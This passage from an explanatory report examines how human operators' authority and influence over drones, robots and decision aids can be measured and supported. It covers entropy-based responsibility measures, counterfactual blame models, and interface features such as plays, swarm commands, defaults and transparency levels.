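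These people had seen the difficulty and decided to wait while the robot tried to solve it. A log that recorded only the waypoint would make them look slower than the novices. However, the evidence for their reasoning is what they said after each tunnel, so it depends on recall, which can be unreliable. The limit of one intervention also gave everyone a reason to hold back. Because the researchers expected people to intervene, the experiment cannot show how often operators would choose to leave a robot alone.

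The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues report that expertise affected timing with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if expertise had no effect. Their analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation, which is the result of treating all 108 trials (27 people in four tunnels) as independent. But a person who is cautious in one tunnel is likely to be cautious in the others. A comparison between people would have only 24 degrees of freedom, so the true p-value is probably higher. The choice of tunnel also affected timing more than expertise did.

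Early intervention did not help the novices much. The area the robot covered after they stepped in did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone, while it covered more after help from the other two groups. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were still the most confident in their interventions, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, against 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the intermediate group, though only 19 of the 27 gave usable ratings.

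Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask explicitly when it needed help. Such requests would also make the operator's behaviour easier to interpret, because the log would record a reply of "carry on" as a decision instead of showing no response at all.

### Authority and exercise together

Published schemes tend to classify authority without recording whether anyone used it. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 86 papers on teams of people and AI systems. They coded the type of authority in each team, such as peer or hierarchical, but not whether the people who had it used it. Only 20 of the papers specified who could see the AI's output, so it is hard to tell from the others who could have considered it. Mavridou and colleagues likewise label robot requirements with terms such as "human-led", which identify who should direct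 a task but not who did.

The following table, made for this report, pairs each answer to one question with each answer to the other. "Authority" here means that the rules permit the person to make the decision, whether or not the command works.

| | The person makes a decision | The person makes no decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Has authority** | A Wing pilot sees the new weather report and pauses the fleet. | A Wing pilot misses the new weather report, and the fleet keeps flying. |
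| **Has no authority** | A search-drone operator lowers the minimum height through an unlocked menu, although only a technician may do so. | A trainee watches the search drones on a spare screen and has no part in directing them. |

Each entry describes one person and one decision, so the same operator can move between cells within a minute. An operator who examines a proposed pass and lets it through belongs in the same cell as the pilot who pauses the fleet, because both had authority and made a decision.

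The operator who changes the minimum height is the awkward case, because they have no authority to exercise but still make a decision that requires it, and the drones carry it out. An outsider who logs in with a stolen password would belong in the same category.

The log may not show what happened in either case. It would list the outsider's commands under the operator's name and might record the height change as an ordinary adjustment. Wu and colleagues distinguish power over an action from power over the official record of it. An investigator who relies on a log therefore needs to know who could have altered or deleted its entries.

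### What the design permits and what happened

Descriptions of a system often list what its design permits, which can be much more than anyone did with it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help engineers find and repair faults in online services. To avoid confusing permission with use, it records the authority each system used under test, defined as the strongest thing the system did without a new human decision, and disregards any greater authority its architecture might allow.

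By this rule, 14 of the 22 systems built on language models only gave advice or analysed data they received. Six more chose what to investigate but could not change the service. Only two made changes themselves, both within preset limits. One of the 14 wrote repair scripts meant for live systems, but its developers had tested only whether the scripts worked, so Zhao and colleagues recorded it as giving advice.

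Their survey codes the machine's authority, but the same rule can apply to the operator. The drone operator has the right to cancel a pass, interrupt one, fly a drone by hand and land the whole fleet. If the operator only cancelled passes, the record of authority used would list only the veto. It would be the same for one cancellation as for a hundred, and it would omit the 60 passes that the operator considered and let through, so the intervention and consideration rates should be reported with it.

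A power may also go unused because it was never needed. If months pass without an emergency, the operator might never touch the "land all" button, and an observer could not tell from this whether the operator would press it in an emergency. Adams and colleagues could identify the pilots who failed to pause the fleet only because they had arranged weather that required a pause.

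## How much does the operator actually influence the outcome?

An operator can study all 200 proposals for low passes, cancel 20 of them and still have little effect on where the drones fly, because the software had already chosen which 200 of the 1,000 cells to propose. The operator's consideration rate would be 100%, but that rate does not measure how much the operator changed the outcome.

The direct way to measure influence is to fly the same search again with the operator choosing differently, but this is seldom possible outside a simulator. An easier method is to use the log to check how well the machine's output alone predicts what the system finally did. If it predicts every action, the operator's choices added nothing to the machine's. If it doesn't help predict the actions at all, they must have come from somewhere else, presumably from the operator.

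Douer and Meyer (2018) built a measure on this idea in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call it comparative causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to the outcome. "Human share" is a safer name, since the number doesn't measure blame or the duties in a job description.

### Entropy and the human share

The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. An event that happens one time in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is less than the fair coin toss because guessing that the event won't happen is usually right.

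If X is the operator's choice, and p(x) is the probability of each possible choice x, the entropy of X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice for someone who already knows the machine's output Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

The inner sum is the entropy of the operator's choices in cases where the machine gave the same output. The outer sum averages these entropies, giving more weight to the outputs that occur more often. The human share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

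human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

It is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the operator's choice, and 1 if the two are independent. The numerator is easiest to calculate from the joint entropy H(X,Y), the uncertainty about the choice and the output together:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

This version suits systems in which the operator makes the final decision. For other systems, Douer and Meyer replace X with the action the system carries out, and Y with everything the machine produced while acquiring information, analysing it and choosing an action. They assume that nothing inside the system is random, so anything about the action that the machine's output doesn't explain must come from the human.

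### The drone search in bits

In the drone search, Y is whether the software proposes a low pass over a cell and X is whether the pass goes ahead. The operator lets 90% of the proposals through and cannot add any. The 1,000 cells therefore fall into three groups:

- 180 cells with a proposal and a pass (probability 0.18)
- 20 cells with a proposal that the operator cancelled (0.02)
- 800 cells with neither (0.80)

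The joint entropy of these three groups is about 0.816 bits. The software proposes 20% of cells, so H(Y) is 0.722 bits. Subtracting that from the joint entropy leaves 0.094 bits for H(X|Y). The drones fly over 18% of cells, so H(X) is 0.680 bits. The human share is 0.094 ÷ 0.680, or about 0.14.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), two follow-up preprints, mistakenly print the last term of the subtraction as H(X). That formula would give the drone operator a share of 0.20.

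An operator who lets every proposal through has a share of 0, because the proposals then fully determine the passes and H(X|Y) is 0. The share is 0 whether the operator considered every proposal or paid no attention, so it cannot be used as evidence that the operator exercised authority.

The formula can also count bad luck as influence. If the operator had been asleep and gusts of wind had stopped the same 20 passes, the log would contain the same three groups of cells and the formula would again give 0.14. This is because the formula assumes that nothing else is random, which would be false here.

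### A modelled weapon and a real dairy

Douer and Meyer first applied the formula to an imaginary weapon that detects objects, labels each one "target" or "noise" and can attack by itself. The operator sees the label, has some separate evidence about the object and makes the final decision. The operator has complete authority over each attack, because they can stop an attack on anything labeled "target" and order one on anything labeled "noise".

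The model describes the skill of the machine and of the operator by their sensitivity, which is the distance between the average reading for a target and the average reading for noise, in standard deviations. A sensitivity of 0 means that they cannot tell the two apart. Each also has a threshold, the strength of evidence they need before calling something a target. In the main example, 20% of objects are targets, and the sensitivities range from 0.6 to 3. The calculation has four steps:

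1. Work out how often the machine will label targets and noise correctly.
2. Use these rates to update the probability that an object is a target, given its label.
3. Give the operator two thresholds, a lenient one for objects labelled "target" and a strict one for objects labelled "noise". Both are the best possible for someone who knows the probabilities and the costs of each kind of mistake.
4. Calculate how often each label goes with each decision, and put the results into the entropy formula.

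The human share depends mostly on the machine's sensitivity relative to the operator's.

| Machine's sensitivity ÷ operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Close to 1 |
| 1, with both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1, with both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Above 2 | Below 0.2 |
| Above 3 | Close to 0 |

These figures apply when the operator and the machine's designers agree about the costs of mistakes. If they disagree, the operator has reason to distrust even a very good machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 0.1 when their thresholds are similar, but rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 when one threshold is more than ten times the other.

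An operator can keep final authority over every attack even as improvements to the machine reduce their influence almost to nothing. In the model, the operator's best policy is to follow the machine because its judgments are more accurate, and more operator influence would mean more mistakes. Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading if the human has little to add. For real weapons, the argument also depends on their forecast that machines will outperform people at tasks such as telling combatants from civilians, which the model takes as an input and does not test.

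Douer and colleagues found a share of 0 at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors is wrong and the container still holds milk. The operator can climb a ladder to check, but this takes about 15 minutes and delays production.

Operators estimated that they could judge the state of a container correctly 90% of the time without looking. The sensors are far more accurate. Even when an operator suspects a false alarm, there is a 99.775% chance that the container is empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary check costs 750. The expected cost of flushing is therefore about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey the alert,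 so the ideal operator's share is 0.

The researchers then asked five people at the factory about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a container of milk. Four of them, including the chief financial officer, held the operator largely or fully responsible for the loss. The fifth, the control-room operator, disagreed. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal. They also did not record what the dairy's operators actually did, so the share of 0 describes what an operator ought to do.

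### Two experiments with rectangles

People are not ideal operators, so Douer and Meyer tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments at Tel Aviv University. Participants played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, though the lengths overlapped. A classification system showed a red light for "defective" or a green one for "intact", and the participant then accepted or rejected the item. Participants earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

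In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a weak system (sensitivity 1) and a strong one (sensitivity 2.3). Half of the students saw rectangles whose lengths overlapped a great deal, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The others saw more distinct rectangles and had a sensitivity of 2.3. All the students judged 100 items with each system, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

The second experiment had 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two strong systems. One system had the best threshold for the students' payoffs. The other showed a red light far too readily, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones.

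Douer and Meyer compared three versions of the human share. The predicted share is what an ideal participant would have, and the measured share comes from the participants' actual choices. For the felt share, participants rated statements such as "I could have similar performance without it" from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning they felt they had contributed more.

| Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
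|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation is 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured and felt shares. Both figures come from only six pairs of averages, and two of the six conditions have identical settings. The model ranked the conditions well, but despite the high correlation, its predictions differed from the measured shares by about 17 percentage points on average. The straight line that best fits the table starts at a measured share of about 37% and rises by only 0.58 points for each point of predicted share.

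The largest errors came from weak participants who used a strong system with a suitable threshold. An ideal participant in this condition would reject about 98% of the items with a red light and 1% of those with a green one, so the light would almost determine the choice and the participant's share of influence would be 12%. The real participants overestimated their own ability and overruled the light much more often, so their share was 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

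This extra influence made their results worse. The participant and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0 in both experiments, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. Participants would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. An organisation could therefore raise its operators' share by making them trust a good system too little.

Participants had a fair sense of when they were contributing more, but they seem to have judged this mainly by how good they thought the system was. In a statistical analysis of what linked the experimental conditions to how much participants felt they contributed, their rating of the system's ability mattered more than their measured share in both experiments. The questions were also mostly about reliance on the system. When participants in the first experiment were asked separately whether a human remains responsible for the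 classification, they still gave average ratings of 4.3 to 5.0 out of 7 for the strong system.

The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback. Operators in real control rooms may not learn for days whether they were right to overrule the machine, so they have less chance to discover how good it is.

### Looking back at a single decision

The weapon calculation is a prospective measure, which predicts an operator's average influence before anyone uses the system. Investigators need a retrospective measure after an accident, and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes three.

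The same entropy formula also applies to past records of repeated work. It cannot work for a single event, because one decision does not reveal how often the operator would have chosen differently. The measure for a single event therefore compares three estimates of the situation: one from the machine's information alone, one from the operator's information alone, and one that combines both in the best possible way. The closer the combined estimate is to the operator's, the higher the operator's share of the information.

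To compare the estimates, Douer and Meyer use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that have no outcomes in common. If D is this distance, the formula is:

share of information = D(combined, machine's) ÷ [D(combined, machine's) + D(combined, operator's)]

In one worked example, a warning system reports a signal. The probability that the signal is real would be 72% based on the system's report alone, 1% based on the operator's own reading alone, and 8% based on both. The combined estimate is a distance of 0.58 from the machine's estimate and 0.16 from the operator's, so the operator supplied 79% of the information. The operator rejects the warning, which turns out to have been correct.

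The third measure is how reasonable the action was. It compares the expected payoff of the chosen action, U(chosen), with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) ÷ e^U(best)

Rejecting the warning had an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it. Rejection was the best action, so it scores 1, even though it led to a loss. Accepting would have scored almost 0.

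Separating the quality of a decision from its result is useful to an investigator, but the score depends on the units. If the same payoffs were in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, the gap between the two actions would shrink from 16 to 0.16, and accepting the warning would score 0.85, even though the decision would be the same. An investigator would have to justify the choice of scale before using the score.

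The share of information has a different limitation because it describes how an ideal person would have interpreted the evidence. The actual operator may have rejected the warning for a bad reason or by pressing the wrong button, so investigators would still need signs that the operator considered the case.

### Testing the entropy measure

Entropy measures unpredictability, so a high human share does not imply good judgement. Suppose the drone operator could also order passes over cells the software had not proposed, and flipped a coin for each of the 1,000 cells. The passes would be independent of the proposals, so the human share would be 1. An operator who flipped a coin only for the 200 proposals would have a share of 0.43, about three times that of the careful operator who cancelled 20.

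Perfectly predictable opposition has the reverse effect. An operator who flew over every cell the software rejected, and none that it proposed, would have a share of 0, because anyone who knew the proposals could predict the passes. If the operator cancelled all 200 proposals, there would be no passes and no uncertainty about them, so the formula would divide 0 by 0 even though the operator had stopped the whole operation.

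A rare but vital veto has almost no effect on the share. If the operator lets 199 passes through and cancels one that would have hit a rescue helicopter, the share is about 0.013. The formula accounts for how often the operator departs from the machine's proposals but gives no extra weight to a departure that saves lives.

The weapon model also cannot show the effect of a default. Douer and Meyer report that approval and veto designs can have the same human share, because the same flow of information describes both. This follows from assuming that the operator always makes a decision, so silence is always deliberate. In practice, an operator may be silent because they are busy on the radio.

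Suppose the drone operator misses 100 of the 200 proposals and turns down 10 of the other 100. In a veto design, 190 passes go ahead and the share is 0.08. In an approval design, 90 go ahead and the same formula gives 0.45. The operator made the same judgements in both, and most of the higher share comes from passes that didn't happen because the operator missed the proposals.

The operator's share also depends on which cases the analyst includes. If the log contains only the 200 proposals, the machine's output is the same in every case and cannot explain why the operator cancelled some of them, so the share rises from 0.14 to 1. If the drones had surveyed 10,000 cells and still made 200 proposals, it would fall to 0.07. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how mathematicians should credit AI assistance, makes the similar point that a percentage split between people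 and machines has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures.

Another difficulty arises when the operator and the machine know the same things. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a method that divides the information from two sources into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide, and what appears only when the two are combined. In these terms, the human share excludes what both provide but includes what appears only in combination.

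The human share and a machine share calculated by the same method need not add up to 1. Both are 0 if the operator and the software always agree because they see the same evidence, such as an orange jacket in the grass, and each would choose a pass for that reason alone. Both can also be 1. This happens if the software can identify the colour of a jacket but only the operator knows which of two equally likely colours the missing person is wearing, because neither source alone helps to predict the pass.

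The weapon model limits this problem by assuming that the operator and the machine observe unrelated properties, such as an object's appearance and its radio emissions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a way to check that assumption with an overlap coefficient, which is the fraction of the machine's cues that the person already knows. When the coefficient is near 1, even a very accurate machine may add little to what the person could work out alone.

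The formula can also miss the operator's earlier influence. Suppose the operator changes a setting so that the software proposes 200 cells instead of 100, and then lets every pass go ahead. The share is 0, although the operator's change sent drones to 100 more cells. This is a serious gap for supervisory control, where much of the job is setting goals and limits. The software can also influence the operator. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that an AI system may shape a person's goals through its suggestions and questions, which makes it hard to separate their contributions by looking at the final output.

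### The stated limits and the replies to them

Douer and Meyer acknowledge several limits. The system has to be stationary, so its probabilities stay the same over time, and ergodic, so a long enough record will reveal them. The analyst also has to know or estimate those probabilities. The weapon model also assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. None of the calculations includes the time a decision takes.

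An operator who learns or tires violates the first condition. Suppose the drone operator lets every proposal through in the first half of the flight and cancels 20% in the second. The share is 0 in the first half and 0.23 in the second, but calculated from the log of the whole flight it is 0.14, which is wrong for both halves. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it stabilizes. This is reasonable when there are many decisions, but with only a few cancellations in each interval, the estimates would vary widely by chance.

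Where the probabilities are uncertain, they recommend trying a range of values to see how much the answer changes. The ratio of the machine's ability to the operator's is often enough to estimate the share within a fairly narrow range. They leave timing to future work and suggest adding a limit on how much information a person can process per second. This limit would matter for an operator who has ten seconds to deal with four proposals, because the current formula treats a cancellation that comes too late as consent.

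### Comparing what happened with an alternative

Other researchers measure influence by asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A model by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer describe, gives a person a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action would have decided the result. If three supervisors all approve a launch that needs two approvals, none of them could have stopped it alone. Each supervisor's vote would have been decisive if one other supervisor had voted differently, so N is 1 and each scores 1/2. Douer and Meyer object that the model applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over many uncertain future events.

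*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a yes-or-no test in which a person is responsible for an outcome if they had an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. The dairy operator who ruined the milk is responsible by this test, because climbing the ladder would have saved it, even though the best policy gives a human share of 0. Both results are correct because the test concerns what the operator could have done that morning, while the human share under the best policy measures how much an operator should add over many alerts.

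The size of the difference matters in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024). They compare the probability of a bad outcome under one action with its probability under a reference action:

blameworthiness = max{0, P(bad outcome | action) − P(bad outcome | reference action)}

Blameworthiness is reduced if the action saved time or money. In the helicopter example, letting the pass go ahead would have made a collision certain, and cancelling it made one impossible. Letting it go ahead therefore has a blameworthiness of 1 relative to cancelling, before any reduction. This value applies to the one decision that mattered most, while the operator's share of 0.013 covers the whole flight.

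George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure responsibility by how much an action restricts another party's movement, instead of by outcomes. They note that formal measures of responsibility, including those based on information theory, take a lot of computation and so suit fairly simple cases with few actions. Their measure is the fraction of the other party's safe moves that an action removes, compared with an expected action. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves 60% of the safe moves that the expected action would have left, the robot scores 0.4. The measure misses responsibility when two robots each block every safe move. Both score 0, because the pedestrian would still have no safe moves if either one were removed.

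All such comparisons depend on the reference action. George and colleagues suggest several candidates, including whatever default or fail-safe action the engineers programmed. In an operator's interface, the default is what the machine does if nobody answers. Using it as the reference distinguishes the two designs that the weapon model treats alike. Suppose the drones fly the same 180 passes under both designs. Without an operator, they would have flown 200 in the veto design and none in the approval design, so the operator changed what happened in 20 cells under the veto design and 180 under the approval design.

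## Which features of an interface let an operator use authority?

Two interfaces may give an operator the same effective authority, but one can take far more effort to use. For example, the operator of the search drones may want to keep them away from a field of cattle. One interface might let the operator draw a no-fly zone around the field, which takes one decision. Another might only let the operator cancel each pass that the software proposes over the field, which takes perhaps dozens of decisions.

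### Forms of command

Steering by hand gives the finest control but requires the most people. In the early 2000s, each uncrewed aircraft that American forces flew over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, all fully occupied with low-level work such as moving a joystick. Other forms of command leave some choices to the machine, so one person can direct several vehicles.

| Command | Example | What the operator decides | What the operator cannot decide with it |
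|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Fly to this point, then to that one | The places and their order | What the drone should do if a place turns out to be unsuitable |
| Play | Search the northern ridge | The routine, the place and the moment to start | Anything for which nobody has written a routine |
| Goal with constraints | Cover the valley by 16:00 and stay above 60 metres | The result and the limits | Which drone does what, and how |
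| Direct swarm command | Push the nearby drones east | The direction in which a group moves | The exact path of each drone |
| Indirect swarm command | Mark a cell as dangerous | The conditions to which the drones respond | Where each drone goes instead |

A waypoint specifies a location but not the reason for going there. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment could send a stuck robot to a point on the map, but they had no command for "find another way round". If a fallen tree covers the waypoint, a robot that has only the coordinates cannot work out whether a spot two metres away would do as well.

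Play calling, a term from team sports, means ordering a prepared routine. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes its use in IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one person directs air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a base. When the operator calls for air surveillance of a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, another plans a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late. The operator has usable authority over the choice of vehicle only if the interface also lets the operator replace the recommended one.

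Operators can have more say before a mission than during it. One early interface design for uncrewed combat aircraft had very detailed screens for writing plays on the ground and very simple ones for calling them in flight. Pilots who helped write the plays have already decided much of what the aircraft will do when they call one.

TECUMSA, an interface for the commander of an army air mission, also uses plays. A single commander directs several crewed and uncrewed aircraft that scout, watch and attack threats in hostile territory, while automation does the continuous manual control. Its developers worked on the design for three years and held two formal evaluations, in which a total of 15 Army aviators completed several hours of simulated air assaults. The developers wanted to find out which controls gave the commander stable and reliable control, and they came to stress that commanders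 had to be able to see how things stood in relation to their goals and to redirect the automation. These are observations of a design under development, so they can suggest which features matter but not how much each one adds.

Giving the machine a goal with constraints leaves it still more to decide. Mendes Pedro and Schulte (2025), in *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions*, propose this approach for helicopter pilots, who would quickly become overloaded if they had to manage a large team of drones while flying. An optimiser assigns each drone its tasks, but it accounts only for the constraints it is given. If the operator orders a search of the valley and forgets to mention the cattle, the plan won't be designed to avoid them. Constraints can also conflict. For example, the drones may be unable to cover the valley by 16:00 without flying below the 60-metre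 limit. Unless the interface shows the conflict and lets the operator choose which limit to relax, the software will make that choice.

### Steering a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that act on local information without a central controller. An operator can steer it directly by changing what some of the robots do, for example by taking control of a leader. The operator can also steer it indirectly by changing something the robots respond to, such as the distance they keep from each other or a virtual beacon on the map.

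Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 31 people use both indirect and direct steering on a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots could find it without help by following a signal that weakened with the square of the distance, but they could not detect the dangerous cells that would disable them. Participants, who received messages about these dangers, could steer indirectly by tapping a cell to mark it as one to avoid, or directly by swiping the screen to push every robot within a set radius. A swipe moves only the robots nearby at the time, whereas a mark can also affect robots that arrive later.

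Participants improved with practice. The researchers periodically paused the task to ask about the state of the swarm, and people who answered more accurately tended to bring the robots closer to the target. Because everyone had both commands, the experiment does not separate the effects of the swipes and the marks.

### Defaults and time limits

Besides approval and veto designs, an interface can let the robot decide when the operator doesn't answer. Johnson's *Coactive Design* describes a robot by Fong that sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer when it was unsure about an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself whether to drive through. Operators of such a robot can predict what it will do without their answer only if they know how it judges obstacles.

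A time limit may come from physics rather than a designer's choice. Johnson's team competed in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, where operators directed a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. A robot that starts to topple needs a correction sooner than that. The operator could do almost nothing to help it balance, so the team focused on developing a reliable walking program.

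When the time limit is a design choice, an earlier warning can be as useful as a longer countdown. IMPACT's alert about a late vehicle is useful because it comes while the operator may still be able to send another one, rather than at the scheduled arrival time, when it could only report a failure.

### Order and grouping

Since the search-drone operator has time to cancel only one of four passes proposed at once, the order in which the interface lists them determines which one the operator can stop. If they are listed in order of arrival, a pass over open grass may be first and one beside a power line third. Sorting by danger would put the pass beside the power line first.

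Grouping items can save more time than sorting them. Suppose all four passes cross the same power line and the interface presents them as one item with one cancel button. The message takes one second to arrive, the operator spends six seconds reading it and one pressing the button, and the signal takes one second to return. All four cancellations arrive after nine seconds, one second before the passes would begin. But the button also cancels any pass the operator would have allowed, so the interface needs a quick way to remove items from the group.

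Frost and colleagues tested a task list that placed the most urgent tasks in the top row. Twenty-four people used it, half with a human teammate and half with an automated one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 4.46 for its priorities and 4.42 for how clearly it showed the steps they needed to take. Despite these high ratings, they complained that they had to open a window to find out whether a task was complete and could not easily see which play belonged to which task. The redesign shows completed steps as shaded segments under each task's icon and gives a task and its plays the same colour.

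A signal on the screen can also be hard to notice. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, a set of fourteen rules drawn from 120 articles and revised after trials with designers, recommends giving each urgent signal a look or sound that no other signal shares. It also recommends showing data in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to keep setting off a hospital alarm, and displaying the patient's normal rate would show staff that the threshold is wrong for this person.

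### Undo and feedback

Some commands are easy to undo, but what the machine has already done in response may be permanent. In Wattearachchi and colleagues' experiment, a long tap removed the mark from a cell, but removing a mark does not bring back a robot that has already made a detour. Similarly, a swipe in the opposite direction will not return scattered robots to their old places.

A preview helps when an undo would come too late. Johnson's team put a virtual arm on the screen that the operator could drag into position before the robot moved. The virtual arm was green if the real arm could reach the position and red if it could not.

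Telling an operator only that a command was "sent" can be misleading. The command may not have reached the drone, or the drone may have received it and been unable to obey. The operator may then turn to the next proposal while the pass they tried to cancel goes ahead. Separate signals for "received" and "pass cancelled" would show which commands need another attempt. Johnson cites a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists who worked with a distant robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong.

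### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson groups the needs of people and machines that work together under three headings.

- Observability means that each can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that each can rely on what the other will do when planning their own actions.
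- Directability, the ability to change what the other is doing, includes suggestions and warnings as well as commands.

All three apply to both the operator and the robot. A robot's warning that makes the operator change course counts as directing the operator, even though the robot has no right to give orders, so directability in this sense is closer to influence than to authority.

An interface needs enough of each property for the work in hand, but Johnson warns against maximising them, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. Hooper, Duffy and colleagues (2015) add in *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog* that directability can conflict with autonomy. A drone that stops for new instructions every few seconds is easy to direct but does little by itself. They suggest that designers first decide which of a machine's functions an operator needs to direct, then rate its directability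 on a five-step scale from "none" to "complete".

### An interdependence analysis, step by step

Johnson uses a table called an interdependence analysis to decide what an interface needs. One example is positioning the robot's hand to grasp a hose, which was part of a task in the robotics competition to pick up the hose and attach it to a tap.

1. Break the task into parts. The robot has to walk up to the hose, and somebody has to recognise it, position the hand, close it and check the grip.
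2. List what each part requires. To position the hand, one has to know where the hose is and which positions the arm can reach.
3. List who could do each part and who could help. Either the robot positions the hand with the operator's support, or the operator does it with the robot's support.
4. Rate whoever does the work. Green means able to do it, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none. Neither the robot nor the operator was fully reliable at positioning the hand, so both are yellow.
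5. Rate the helper, for whom the colours have other meanings. Red means that no help is possible, orange that the work cannot succeed without the help, yellow that help makes it more reliable, and green that help makes it more efficient. Both are yellow again.
6. Choose which arrangements to support. Since each could make up for the other's failures, the team supported both.
7. Write down what each needs to observe, predict and direct. The operator has to see the hand and the hose, know in advance whether the arm can reach, and be able to move it. The robot has no ability to recognise a hose, so it needs the operator to show it where the hose is.
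8. Build something that meets these needs, then check whether it has changed any other part of the table.

The virtual arm met the operator's needs, and the team added a virtual hose to meet the robot's. The operator dragged the virtual hose onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen. The operator could then see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back, which happened 34 times in five runs.

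The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in those runs and moved the joints individually for the other 1%. Moving the joints individually was slow and awkward, but without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. Frequency of use would therefore have been a poor guide to which commands to keep.

The team won the competition with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. That is encouraging for the method but doesn't show how much it contributed, since the teams also differed in their software and operators.

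### How much the machine explains

An operator may need to know more than what a machine is doing to judge whether to stop it. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues, working for the US Army, published a model that divides the explanations given by an agent (software that makes recommendations or acts for the operator) into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current goals, status and plan, level 2 covers the reasoning behind the plan, and level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including how uncertain the agent is. A search drone might report "low pass over this cell" at level 1, add "orange patch in the grass" at level 2, and add "probably clothing, and the pass will use 4% of the battery" at level 3.

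In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues tested the model with people who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. In each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant carried out 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time. As the agent explained more, participants chose better and trusted it more, and their workload and response times did not rise.

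Operators get plenty of practice at rejecting advice from an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight. The result may not hold for an agent that is wrong once in a thousand missions, because operators might stop reading its explanations.

More explanation does not always help, either. In two experiments on complacency, the readiness to accept an agent's advice without enough checking, the effect of seeing the agent's reasoning depended on what other information people had. In the first, seeing the reasoning made people less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again and worsened their performance. In the second, people had more information about their surroundings and rejected more of the agent's recommendations, and seeing its reasoning made little difference. An operator deciding whether to veto a pass may therefore benefit more from a clear view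 of the ground than from a longer explanation by the software.

### Choosing between plans in a fighter cockpit

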